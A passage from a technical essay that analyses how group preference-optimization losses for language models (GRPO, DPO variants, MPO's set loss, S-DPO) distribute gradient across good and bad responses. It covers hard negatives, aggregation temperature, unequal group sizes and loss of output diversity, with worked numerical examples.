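the gradient of the log-odds of success. It points in the same direction as the right answers' average gradient but is $1/(1-p)$ times as long. At $p=0.5$ the signal doubles, while the noise from one right and one wrong answer grows by only 41 percent even if their gradients are uncorrelated.

The main difference from DPO is that this identity holds for responses sampled from the current policy. In a fixed dataset, the responses come from another model or an older policy, so the same difference of gradients is not guaranteed to point towards a higher chance of success. Online DPO is closer to GRPO in this respect, but it still weights each pair by its margin relative to the reference model.

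Wu and colleagues' method, 2-GRPO, samples two responses to each prompt. If one is right and the other wrong, their advantages are 1 and −1. If both are right or both wrong, the pair has no effect. When the policy's success rate on a prompt is $p$, a mixed pair occurs with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the average update is $\nabla_\theta p$, the gradient of the success rate. GRPO with many responses per prompt divides this gradient by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Compared with 2-GRPO, this doubles the weight of a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time and multiplies by 3.3 the weight of one that it answers correctly 10 percent of the time.

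Two attempts at a hard problem will rarely include a right answer, but Wu and colleagues argue that the total number of attempts matters, since smaller groups allow more visits to each problem on the same budget. If each attempt has probability $p=0.05$ of being right, one group of 16 has a 56 percent chance of containing both a right and a wrong answer. Eight separate pairs have a 55 percent chance of including at least one mixed pair, even if the policy does not improve between them. On easy problems, pairs waste more data than larger groups do. At $p=0.9$, 82 percent of pairs have two matching results.

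In experiments with mathematics problems, 2-GRPO kept 98.1 percent of the average performance of GRPO with groups of 16. This is evidence that GRPO does not need large groups, but it does not establish that GRPO is a form of DPO. For two right-or-wrong answers, 2-GRPO makes the same update as RLOO, an existing reinforcement-learning method that subtracts the other responses' average reward from each response's own. The usual theory of RLOO already implies that two responses give an unbiased gradient, so the result is consistent with that theory as well as with the view that GRPO is a form of DPO.

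Yari and Koto argue the opposite, that GRPO wastes contrastive information, because it reduces the roughly $G^2/2$ pairwise orderings in a group of $G$ responses to $G$ advantages. Their method, AMIR-GRPO, adds a DPO-style loss on every pair whose rewards differ by more than a threshold. With the eight ratings above and a threshold of 1.5, it would use 23 of the 28 pairs. AMIR-GRPO adjusts the weight on the added loss during training to keep that loss's share of the total within a target range.

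The count of pairs overstates what GRPO loses, since the $G$ rewards already determine all the orderings. GRPO also uses every pair implicitly. For any rewards,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i=\frac1G\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j),$$

so each pair has a weight proportional to its difference in reward. This holds for graded rewards as well as right-or-wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues say that GRPO works only with verifiable rewards, but the formula accepts any numbers, and Yari and Koto combine rewards for correctness, format and well-calibrated confidence.

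AMIR-GRPO adds a DPO-style term that weights pairs differently, pushing hardest on those that the policy still has in the wrong order relative to the reference model, whatever the size of the reward gap. Yari and Koto also expect this term to correct the weak penalty on long wrong answers, but it too averages log-probabilities over tokens, so its push on each token of a long answer is diluted in the same way. Including a bad answer in several pairs can strengthen the penalty on it, but does not remove the dependence on length.

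## How log-sum-exp divides the gradient among the responses

A response's gradient coefficient is the derivative of the loss with respect to that response's score. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a negative coefficient raises the score and a positive one lowers it. The *push* on a response is the size of its coefficient. With DPO's scores, the push on the response's log-probability is $\beta$ times as large. The group losses differ greatly in how they divide the push among good and bad responses.

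### The gradient of the set loss

Write $S_P$ and $S_N$ for the sums of $e^u$ over the positives and the negatives. The modelled chance that the positives win is $\rho=S_P/(S_P+S_N)$, so the set loss is

$$-\log\rho=\log(S_P+S_N)-\log S_P.$$

The derivative of a log-sum-exp with respect to one of its scores is that score's softmax share. A positive's score appears in both terms, which gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{set}}}{\partial u_i}=\frac{e^{u_i}}{S_P+S_N}-\frac{e^{u_i}}{S_P}=-(1-\rho)\,\frac{e^{u_i}}{S_P}.$$

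A negative's score appears only in the first term:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{set}}}{\partial u_j}=\frac{e^{u_j}}{S_P+S_N}=(1-\rho)\,\frac{e^{u_j}}{S_N}.$$

In the middle expression above, Gupta and colleagues write the positive's coefficient as the difference between its share of the whole group and its share of the positives.

The factor $1-\rho$ is the modelled probability that the negatives are preferred. It sets both the total upward weight on the positives and the total downward weight on the negatives. Each total is 0.01 for a prompt with $\rho=0.99$ and 0.8 for one with $\rho=0.2$. The softmax shares divide each total among the responses in its group. With one response in each group, both shares are 1 and $1-\rho$ is DPO's weight, $\sigma(-m)$.

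The upward and downward totals are equal in every group loss in this section. Each loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss. The gradient coefficients must therefore sum to zero.

A prompt can lose almost all its weight while one of its positives still scores badly. If the positives score 5 and −3 and two negatives both score 0, the higher-scoring positive alone brings $\rho$ to 0.987. The gradient on the other positive then has a magnitude of about 0.000004, compared with 0.476 under the all-pairs loss.

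### Coefficients for the other group losses

Leng and colleagues list the coefficients of the positives for four group losses. The table also includes the coefficients of the negatives and covers two more losses. A positive response has softmax share $p_i$ among the positives, and a negative response has softmax share $q_j$ among the negatives. For any response, $s_i$ is its softmax share of the whole group and $t_i$ is its InfoNCA target. As before, there are $k$ positives and $n$ negatives.

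| Loss | Upward push on positive $i$ | Downward push on negative $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-margin | $\frac1k\,\sigma(\bar u_N-\bar u_P)$ | $\frac1n\,\sigma(\bar u_N-\bar u_P)$ |
| All-pairs | $\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{j\in N}\sigma(u_j-u_i)$ | $\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i\in P}\sigma(u_j-u_i)$ |
| One-against-many, averaged | $\frac1k\,\sigma(\text{LSE}(u_N)-u_i)$ | $q_j\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i\in P}\sigma(\text{LSE}(u_N)-u_i)$ |
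| Set loss | $(1-\rho)\,p_i$ | $(1-\rho)\,q_j$ |
| Mult-DPO | $1-k\,s_i$ | $k\,s_j$ |
| InfoNCA | $t_i-s_i$ | $s_j-t_j$ |

For the ranking loss, the net upward push on a response is 1 minus the sum of its softmax shares in every step up to and including its own. The last-place response has a share of 1 in the final step, which cancels the 1 and leaves only the downward pushes from the earlier steps.

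A minus sign reverses the direction of the push. Mult-DPO pushes a positive down once its share of the whole group exceeds $1/k$, and InfoNCA once its share exceeds the target. The first four losses in the table never push a positive down, although training can still lower its probability indirectly, through changes in the shared network.

### One example, four losses

Take two positives with scores of 1 and 0, and two negatives with scores of 0.5 and −1.5. The exponentials sum to 3.718 for the positives and 1.872 for the negatives, so $\rho$ is 0.665 and the set loss has a total push of 0.335 in each direction. The softmax shares are 0.731 and 0.269 among the positives, and 0.881 and 0.119 among the negatives. Multiplying these shares by 0.335 gives the first row:

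| Loss | Positive at 1 | Positive at 0 | Negative at 0.5 | Negative at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set loss | up 0.245 | up 0.090 | down 0.295 | down 0.040 |
| All-pairs | up 0.113 | up 0.201 | down 0.250 | down 0.065 |
| One-against-many, averaged | up 0.204 | up 0.326 | down 0.467 | down 0.063 |
| Mean-margin | up 0.134 | up 0.134 | down 0.134 | down 0.134 |

All the losses except mean-margin put most of their downward push on the high-scoring negative. Its share is 88 percent under the set loss and the one-against-many loss, and 79 percent under the all-pairs loss.

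The set loss is the only one that favours the positive already ahead, pushing it 2.7 times as hard as the other positive. The all-pairs and one-against-many losses push harder on the positive that is behind, by factors of 1.8 and 1.6. Those two losses give each positive its own log-sigmoid terms, whose gradients shrink as that positive gets further ahead. The set loss adds all the positives into one sum of exponentials, which increases fastest when the largest exponent is raised.

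Mult-DPO, by contrast, pushes the leading positive up less than the other one. In this example, it pushes the positive with a score of 1 up by 0.027 and the positive with a score of 0 up by 0.642. If the leading positive had a score of 2, Mult-DPO would push it down by 0.440.

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues had already faced the same choice in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), where they trained networks to give similar representations to images of the same class. They compared summing over the positives inside the log, which weights each positive by its softmax share, with averaging over them outside the log, which gives each a weight of $1/k$. A ResNet-50 classified 67.4 percent of ImageNet test images correctly with the sum inside and 78.7 percent with the average outside. *CoNe* (2023) rewrites the loss with the sum inside as a log-sigmoid of the difference between two log-sum-exps,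 which is the form of the set loss, and notes that it favours easy positives and hard negatives.

That is a large gap, but it is indirect evidence about language models. The outside version keeps all the positives in the denominator, unlike the one-against-many loss, so its coefficients are those of Mult-DPO divided by $k$. Its scores are also similarities between images, not changes in probability relative to a reference model.

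### Hard negatives

For one positive and several negatives, Chen and colleagues write the gradient of S-DPO as

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\text{LSE}(u_N)-u_w\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\sum_{j\in N}q_j\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\Big].$$

The positive gets the whole upward push, and the negatives share an equal downward push in proportion to $q_j$. A *hard negative* is one with a high score relative to the other negatives. Chen and colleagues argue that a recommender is more likely to choose a hard negative by mistake, so training should lower its score most. Khosla and colleagues note that older image losses with one positive and one negative usually needed a separate search for hard examples. The softmax weights make this search unnecessary because they already give hard negatives a larger push, an effect Leng and colleagues call "smooth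 hard-negative mining".

The score is relative to the reference model, so a response can have a high score even if the policy is unlikely to generate it. Suppose $\beta=1$, the value in S-DPO's main experiments. One wrong title has a probability of 0.2 under both models, so its score is 0. Another has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model and 0.002 under the policy, so its score is 0.693. The second title receives two-thirds of the push, although the policy is 100 times more likely to generate the first. The S-DPO paper interprets the score as absolute preference, which requires a nearly uniform reference model, but its reference model has already had supervised training on recommendations.

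*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same two factors for models that process images. Its negatives are other images paired with the same text, three per example, chosen to cover different mismatches such as the wrong object or the wrong colour. The three can still have very unequal effects, since an image that scores 4 above each of the other two receives 96 percent of the gradient divided among them.

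Chen and colleagues compared S-DPO with ordinary DPO, which used the same three negatives in three separate pairs. They measured how often the model's first choice was the right item.

| Dataset | DPO, one negative | DPO, three separate pairs | S-DPO, three negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | 63.4% | 64.1% | 64.8% |
| MovieLens | 49.5% | 49.5% | 52.6% |
| Goodreads | 63.8% | 66.3% | 66.6% |

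S-DPO's lead over the separate pairs is small. The MovieLens results are all multiples of 1/95, which suggests a test set of 95 cases and a difference of only three cases. Separate pairs also push harder on the higher-scoring negatives, and the softmax only strengthens that tendency, so this is not a comparison with and without hard-negative weighting.

The validation loss fell faster and further under S-DPO than under DPO, at least partly because S-DPO uses more negatives. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to hard-negative mining, but at the start of training every score is zero, so no negative is harder than another. S-DPO's total gradient weight is then $n/(n+1)$, or 0.75 with three negatives, compared with 0.5 for DPO. Its loss also starts higher, at $\log(n+1)$, or 1.386 compared with 0.693, so it has further to fall.

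### When a high-scoring negative is a good answer

A high-scoring negative may be a bad response that the policy scores too highly or a good response that was mislabeled. The gradient is the same in both cases. In the four-response example, if the negative at 0.5 is a mislabeled good answer, the set loss still gives it 88 percent of the downward push.

Randomly sampled negatives make such errors likely, because the user might have enjoyed some of the titles that S-DPO treats as negatives. A good recommender will tend to score those titles highly, so the gradient pushes them down more than the titles the user would have disliked. An exact-answer checker for mathematics problems makes fewer such errors, but it can still reject a correct answer because of its format.

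*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) describes the same problem in training image models without labels. The positive is an altered copy of an image, and every other image is a negative, including other pictures of the same kind of object. The most similar images are the most likely to show the same kind of object, and a loss that concentrates on hard negatives pushes those images away most strongly.

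The losses differ in how much push a single response can receive. Under the mean-margin and all-pairs losses, the push on one negative never exceeds $1/n$. Under the set loss and the one-against-many loss, it can approach 1. Suppose eight positives score 0, seven true negatives score −2 and one mislabelled good answer scores 2. The downward push on the mislabelled answer is:

| Loss | Push on the mislabelled answer | Share of the total downward push |
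|---|---|---|
| Mean-margin | 0.023 | 13% |
| All-pairs | 0.110 | 51% |
| Set loss | 0.452 | 89% |
| One-against-many, averaged | 0.791 | 89% |

Ratings, where they exist, can reduce the risk. W-MPO, the weighted set loss of Gupta and colleagues, adds to each response's score a constant $\alpha_w$ times the distance between its rating and the prompt's average rating. In the previous section's group of eight, D was a borderline negative with a score of 0.5 and a rating of 5, equal to the average. H was a clear failure with a score of −1 and a rating of 1. Under the plain set loss, D takes 39 percent of the downward push and H takes 9 percent. With $\alpha_w=0.5$, D's share falls to 16 percent and H's rises to 26 percent.

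An appendix to the same paper instead defines the adjustment with a signed deviation, which is negative for responses below the average. That would shrink the weight of the worst responses and raise D's share to 62 percent, the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues intend. The absolute distance used in the main text has the intended effect.

W-MPO cannot help if the judge confidently gives a good answer a very low rating. The weighting then increases the push on it.

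### Aggregation temperature

A temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly log-sum-exp concentrates on the highest scores:

$$\text{LSE}_\tau(u)=\tau\log\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{u_k/\tau}.$$

Its derivative with respect to each score is the softmax share computed from $u/\tau$. The set loss has $\tau=1$. For the negatives at 0.5 and −1.5, other temperatures give these results:

| $\tau$ | Aggregate score | Share of the negative at 0.5 | Share of the negative at −1.5 |
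|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.627 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 6.481 | 0.550 | 0.450 |

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the aggregate approaches the maximum score, and the highest-scoring response receives all of the gradient. As $\tau$ grows, the responses' shares of the gradient become equal, and the aggregate approaches the average score plus $\tau\log n$. At $\tau=10$, this approximation gives $-0.5 + 6.931 = 6.431$. The added constant depends on the group's size but not on the scores, so it cancels in a set loss that has the same temperature and number of responses on each side. The high-temperature limit of that loss is therefore the mean-margin loss. Its low-temperature limit is a pairwise loss between the highest-scoring positive and the highest-scoring negative.

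Wang and Liu trained image models with the two extreme weightings of negatives in a one-against-many loss. The model learned nothing useful when only the hardest negative counted. Weighting all negatives equally worked much worse than the ordinary loss, but became competitive once they dropped the easy negatives and weighted the rest equally. Their results suggest that concentrating somewhat on hard negatives helps, and that log-sum-exp is only one way to do this.

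Lower temperatures separate similar items more sharply but make training more sensitive to mislabelled negatives. A fixed temperature has to compromise between these effects, so *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) adapts the temperature during training. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses several temperatures, with low ones to separate narrow subclasses and higher ones for broad classes. Neither result gives a suitable temperature for language models, because these methods compare image representations and language model scores have a different scale.

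What matters is the gap between scores divided by the temperature. Consider two responses with average log-probabilities per token of −0.4 and −0.6. At $\tau=1$ their shares are 0.55 and 0.45, which is close to equal weighting. At $\tau=0.05$ they are 0.98 and 0.02. In the table below, the multiplier is $\beta$ or $1/\tau$, whichever the loss uses:

| What the loss scores | Difference between two responses | Multiplier | Softmax shares |
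|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | 0.2 | 1 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Average log-probability per token | 0.2 | 20 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| Total log-probability of 200 tokens | 40 | 1 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| Total log-ratio to the reference model | 5 | 0.1 | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Total log-ratio to the reference model | 40 | 0.1 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| Average log-ratio per token | 0.1 | 2 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
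| Average log-ratio per token | 0.1 | 15 | 0.82 and 0.18 |

The last two rows use the lowest and highest $\beta$ that Leng and colleagues tried in their fixed-dataset experiments. These experiments average log-ratios over tokens, so their values of $\beta$ are much larger than the usual 0.1 for whole responses. Depending on the setup, the same loss can therefore behave almost like a mean-margin loss or almost like a maximum.

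*DGPO* weights the responses almost equally because it uses average log-probabilities with temperatures of 0.8 for the positives and 1.2 for the negatives. A difference of 0.2 per token gives two positives shares of 0.56 and 0.44, and two negatives shares of 0.54 and 0.46. The DGPO paper describes its log-sum-exp as a smooth substitute for selecting the higher-scoring responses, but at these temperatures differences in likelihood change the weights only slightly. The extra network's consistency estimates can matter more. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.6 for two positives give a weight ratio of 1.5 from this term alone, compared with 1.28 from the difference in likelihood.

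In DPO-style losses, $\beta$ acts as an inverse temperature, so a larger $\beta$ sharpens the shares. It also multiplies the gradient on the log-probabilities by a larger factor and makes $1-\rho$ approach zero sooner once the positives are ahead. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 5 and got the best overall results with 1. They explain this as a balance between learning the ranking and preserving what the model already knows. Sharper hard-negative weighting may also have contributed, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

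At the start of training with a reference model, all the scores are zero, so the positives have equal shares, as do the negatives, whatever the temperature. If the groups are the same size, the set loss, the all-pairs loss and the mean-margin loss then have identical gradients, which diverge only as the scores spread out. Without a reference model, the shares are unequal from the first step because some responses are already more likely than others.

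### Unequal groups

When all the scores are equal, the set loss's total push depends only on how many responses are on each side:

$$1-\rho=\frac{n}{k+n}.$$

With $k$ positives and $n$ negatives, the margin starts at $\log(k/n)$. One positive and seven negatives give a margin of −1.95 and a gradient weight of 0.875, while seven positives and one negative give +1.95 and 0.125. Before the policy has changed at all, the first prompt is therefore weighted as if the policy had ranked its responses badly, and the second as if it were nearly solved.

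Among the losses in the four-response example, only the set loss and the one-against-many loss have this dependence:

| Push at equal scores, group of eight | 1 positive, 7 negatives | 4 and 4 | 7 positives, 1 negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set loss, total | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Set loss, each positive | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.018 |
| Set loss, each negative | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| One-against-many, total | 0.875 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
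| Mean-margin or all-pairs, total | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Gupta and colleagues derive the size of the gradient on each positive in the unweighted loss, which is $n/[k(k+n)]$ for a group with $k$ positives and $n$ negatives. In a group of eight, a lone positive gets 49 times the gradient that each of seven positives gets. The gradient on each negative has size $1/(k+n)$, regardless of how many responses are positive.

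Whether this weighting makes sense depends on how the responses are split into positives and negatives. Suppose a judge gives one response a 9 and the other seven an 8. The average is 8.125, so a threshold at the average produces one positive and seven negatives, and the prompt starts with a weight of 0.875. If the judge instead gives seven responses a 9 and one a 1, there are seven positives and one negative, and the weight is 0.125. The set loss therefore gives the prompt whose ratings barely differ seven times as much weight as the other. W-MPO largely corrects this, changing the starting weights to 0.83 and 0.74 when $\alpha_w=0.5$.

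The weighting is easier to justify when the policy writes the responses and a checker marks them right or wrong, because having few positives then means that the problem is hard for the policy. Let $p$ be the chance that the policy writes a right answer, and suppose the reference model is a copy of the current policy, so that all the scores are zero. The difference between the average log-probability gradients of right and wrong answers has the expected value $\nabla_\theta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as the previous section showed. Multiplying by the set loss's weight and averaging over groups of $G$ responses gives an expected update in the direction

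$$\big[1-(1-p)^{G-1}\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log p.$$

The bracket accounts for groups with no right answers, from which the loss learns nothing. In large groups, the first update therefore raises the log of the success rate. Since $\nabla_\theta\log p$ is $\nabla_\theta p$ divided by $p$, harder problems get more weight. The multiplier on $\nabla_\theta p$ compares with that of GRPO as follows:

| Success rate | Set loss, groups of eight | GRPO, large groups |
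|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 3.3 |

GRPO gives extra weight to both hard and easy problems, while the set loss gives it mainly to hard ones. This calculation applies only at the start of training, because $1-\rho$ also depends on what the policy has learned once the scores move away from zero.

Leng and colleagues used equal numbers of positives and negatives in their fixed-dataset experiments, so the set loss started with a total weight of 0.5 on every prompt. In their online experiments, the policy wrote eight responses and a checker sorted them into positives and negatives, so the numbers varied and the starting weight varied with them. An optimiser such as AdamW largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, but it cannot cancel differences between prompts in the same batch.

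A developer who wants every prompt to start with the same weight can divide each sum of exponentials by the number of responses in it:

$$-\log\frac{S_P/k}{S_P/k+S_N/n}.$$

This subtracts $\log k$ and $\log n$ from the two log-sum-exps, so every prompt starts at 0.5, while the shares within each group stay the same. Both sums need the correction. Khosla and colleagues' version with the sum inside the log also includes a factor of $1/k$ there, but only in the numerator, where it adds a constant to the loss and doesn't change the gradient.

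Equal group sizes do not make the constants cancel if the temperatures differ. DGPO has three solutions on each side, but its two temperatures add constants of $0.8\log 3$ and $1.2\log 3$. Leaving aside the consistency and uncertainty terms, the margin starts 0.44 lower than it would with equal temperatures, which has the same effect as a required margin.

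## Which good answers the policy learns

Under the set loss, the good answer with the highest score gets the largest upward push, and this advantage can grow over many steps. The papers on group losses do not derive the long-run result, so the derivation below is original. It assumes that each response's score can change without affecting the others and that training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

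### Positives drift apart and negatives converge

A positive's score rises at the rate $(1-\rho)\,e^{u_i}/S_P$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt}e^{-u_i}=-e^{-u_i}\,(1-\rho)\,\frac{e^{u_i}}{S_P}=-\frac{1-\rho}{S_P}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every positive, so the difference between any two positives' values of $e^{-u}$ never changes.

Suppose two positives start with scores of 0.1 and 0. Their values of $e^{-u}$ are 0.905 and 1, which differ by 0.095. As the first positive's score rises without limit, its $e^{-u}$ falls toward zero and the second's falls toward 0.095. An $e^{-u}$ of 0.095 corresponds to a score of 2.35, which the second positive's score can never exceed.

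For every negative, $e^{-u}$ grows at the same rate, $(1-\rho)/S_N$. The differences between these values again stay constant, but the values grow without limit, so the scores converge. Two negatives with scores that start at 0.5 and −1.5 are only 0.18 apart when the higher score reaches −3.

The other group losses treat the positives differently. With two negatives that both start at 0, the second positive's score compares with the leader's as follows:

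| Leader's score | Set loss | Mean-margin | One-against-many, averaged | All-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 2.90 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The mean-margin loss pushes both positives equally, so the gap stays at 0.1. Under the all-pairs and one-against-many losses, the push on a positive weakens as that positive moves ahead of the negatives, so the second positive catches up. Once both are far ahead, $e^{u}$ rises at nearly the same rate for each, so the difference in $e^{u}$ stays roughly constant. As both values grow, the gap between the scores shrinks to zero.

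A higher aggregation temperature $\tau$ weakens the drift, because the difference that stays constant is then between values of $e^{-u/\tau}$. For the same starting scores, the second positive's limit is 0.85 at $\tau=0.5$, 2.35 at $\tau=1$ and 46 at $\tau=10$.

A small $\beta$ has a similar effect. Suppose one positive's log-ratio to the reference model is 10 and another's is 0. At $\beta=0.1$, training can never raise the second log-ratio above 4.6. At $\beta=0.01$, the value Gupta and colleagues used in their main experiments, the limit is 235, which training is unlikely to approach.

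### Where a head start comes from

When training starts from the reference model, every score is initially zero. If the scores moved independently, the plain set loss would keep all the positives equal, so something else must put one of them ahead.

W-MPO weights responses by their ratings, so it directly favors higher-rated positives. In the earlier group of eight responses, the positives A, B and C were rated 5, 3 and 2 points above the average. With $\alpha_w=0.5$ and all scores starting at zero, A's score can rise without limit, while B's stops at 0.46 and C's at 0.25. The effect is much weaker in the published code, which also multiplies the rating term by $\beta$. With the recommended rating divisor of 10 and $\beta=0.01$, a rating 5 points above the average increases a response's weight by only 0.5 percent.

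*DGPO* has no reference model, so its positives already have different scores at the first step. If we ignore its consistency and uncertainty terms, the drift should be mild, because an average log-probability cannot rise above zero. Suppose two positives start at −0.4 and −0.6 with a temperature of 0.8. If the first reaches zero, the second reaches −0.31, which is a typical token probability of 0.74.

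DPO's scores have a ceiling too, since a probability cannot exceed 1. If the reference model's log-probability for a response is −100, the response's score at $\beta=0.1$ is at most 10.

The larger simplification is that the scores move independently. Real responses share the policy's parameters, so raising one answer's score usually raises the scores of similar answers, and two positives that differ only in wording will probably rise together. Gupta and colleagues also train for a single epoch, so the policy sees each group only once and any drift has to carry over from one prompt to the next. For example, if answers with numbered lists have gained on earlier prompts, they may start with higher scores on the next one and be raised more. The drift would then favour a style or a solution method rather than a particular text. No experiment has directly tested this prediction.

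### What MPO's theory establishes

Gupta and colleagues prove that the set loss reaches a stationary point as the negatives' probabilities go to zero. They contrast this with InfoNCA, which matches a target distribution over all the responses. The result does not determine which positives keep their probability, because once the negatives' probabilities are zero, $\rho$ is 1 and every gradient coefficient is zero, whether two positives score 5 and 5 or 5 and −3.

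Their simplified analysis of training cannot reveal a drift either, because it gives all the positives the same score. It also gives the negatives the same score as the positives at every step, so $\rho$ never changes and the positives' scores rise at a constant rate. For a single pair, the positive's score after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ is then $\eta t/2$, which is 5 when $\eta t=10$. If the negative's score instead falls as the positive's rises, gradient flow gives 1.45, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

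A further lemma shows that when the positives have different weights, their scores rise in proportion to those weights. Gupta and colleagues note that this is a linear approximation for small changes in score. It describes the start of the drift under W-MPO but not the later stage, when the gap between the leading response and the others widens.

The paper's other main theorem bounds the trained policy's bias in an attribute of its responses, such as length. The bias is the gap between the policy's average value of the attribute and the average over all acceptable answers. With $k$ positives per prompt, the expected bias is at most $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, where $\sigma$ bounds the attribute's standard deviation.

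The proof draws $k$ acceptable answers at random, and their average is usually within about $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ of the true average. It then sets the policy's average equal to the plain average of those $k$ answers. This step requires the policy to generate the positives equally often, which the set loss does not guarantee. With eight equally likely positives, the typical error on one prompt is $0.35\sigma$. If one positive has 90 percent of the probability and the other seven share the rest equally, the error is $0.90\sigma$, nearly the same as with a single positive.

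Even where the assumption holds, the theorem does little to show that using groups helps. The bias is an average over prompts, so random errors on different prompts largely cancel. With $M$ prompts and $k$ positives per prompt, the typical error is about $\sigma/\sqrt{Mk}$. For the roughly 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, the main training dataset in the MPO paper, that is already only $0.004\sigma$ with one positive per prompt. The proof also doesn't use the set loss, so the same argument would apply to supervised fine-tuning on the positives. And it assumes randomly drawn acceptable answers, whereas the MPO experiments with newly generated responses use the two out of five that a reward model rates highest.

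### The sum inside or outside the log

The set loss has the same form as the version of the image-recognition loss that has the sum over positives inside the log. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) derives that version from the requirement that the highest-scoring positive outscore the highest-scoring negative. One positive that outscores every negative is enough to meet it.

Suppose two positives have softmax shares of 0.5 and 0.01 in the whole group. Doubling the weaker one's share to 0.02, with the other unchanged, lowers the loss by 0.02 if the average over positives is inside the log and by 0.35 if it is outside. Putting the average outside the log therefore creates a much stronger incentive to raise the share of a weak positive.

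The outside version's large lead in the ImageNet comparison by Khosla and colleagues fits this account. They conjecture that the inside version has a worse gradient because it lacks an effective correction for bias among the positives. The two gradients become identical if each positive is replaced by the average of the positives' representations. They also argue for the outside version on the grounds that, by Jensen's inequality, its loss is never smaller than the inside loss, so minimising the outside loss also limits the inside loss. The gradient argument is more persuasive, because a larger loss is not necessarily better to train on.

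The comparison may overstate the problem for language models. An image classifier should recognise every picture of a dog, so a neglected positive is a likely error, but a person who asks a chatbot a question needs only one good answer. Neglected positives matter more when a user samples many answers, when developers use the model to generate training data, or when the answers represent different opinions.

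### How reward gaps reduce diversity

Group losses are not needed for a policy to lose variety. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace much of the loss to the KL penalty in RLHF and DPO. If a fraction $p$ of judges prefer one of two responses, the best policy gives that response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}.$$

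Suppose that 80 percent of judges prefer A to B and the reference model makes them equally likely. At $\beta=1$, the policy generates A 80 percent of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds of A over B rise from 4 to 1 to $4^{10}$ to 1, so the policy generates A 99.9999 percent of the time. The minority's preferred answer almost disappears even when the optimisation works correctly.

In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) generated preferences among three responses with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then trained a small softmax policy on them. With almost no regularisation ($10^{-5}$), the DPO and IPO policies both put all their probability on the strongest response. With a regularisation strength of 100, both stayed at the reference model.

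Their alternative, EXPO, fits Bradley–Terry directly to the policy's probabilities, so its target policy generates the three responses 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. They also tested it on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, by sampling 25 responses per prompt. The proportion of distinct two-word sequences was 0.29 for DPO and 0.33 to 0.35 for the two versions of EXPO. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap between responses, was 0.93 for DPO and 0.88 to 0.90 for EXPO. The improvements were modest, and the responses still overlapped heavily.

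Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), splits the KL penalty into two terms. One rewards entropy, or variety, with strength $\alpha$. The other discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference model, with strength $\beta$. The resulting pairwise loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,\Delta_\theta-\beta\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ are the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one under the policy and under the reference model. Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives DPO. A larger $\alpha$ flattens the distribution over whole responses, and $\alpha=1$ restores the 80–20 split in the example. Smaller increases flatten it much less. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the policy still generates A 99.9 percent of the time.

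Developers more often add variety by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution over each token separately. A long response then has many chances to include a bad token. At a temperature of 1.4, a model trained with DPO produced non-words and broken sentences. SPL, at least at its optimum, keeps the ranking of complete responses, so the best ones remain the most likely.

For chat, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. In all nine plots, SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature, and in six it beat every sampling method they tried.

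They also gave a model 128 attempts at each problem in a set of 200 from each of two mathematics datasets. On the hardest grade-school problems, SPL's chance of solving a problem at least once was 10 percent higher than DPO's, and SPL matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely method usually works.

Some concentration may be useful. Raters disagree on 37 percent of comparisons in the chat data, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that much of this is noise. If so, amplifying the majority's preference removes random errors, as a majority vote would. Their best results came from values of $\alpha$ between DPO's setting and 1.

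### Concentration among equally good answers

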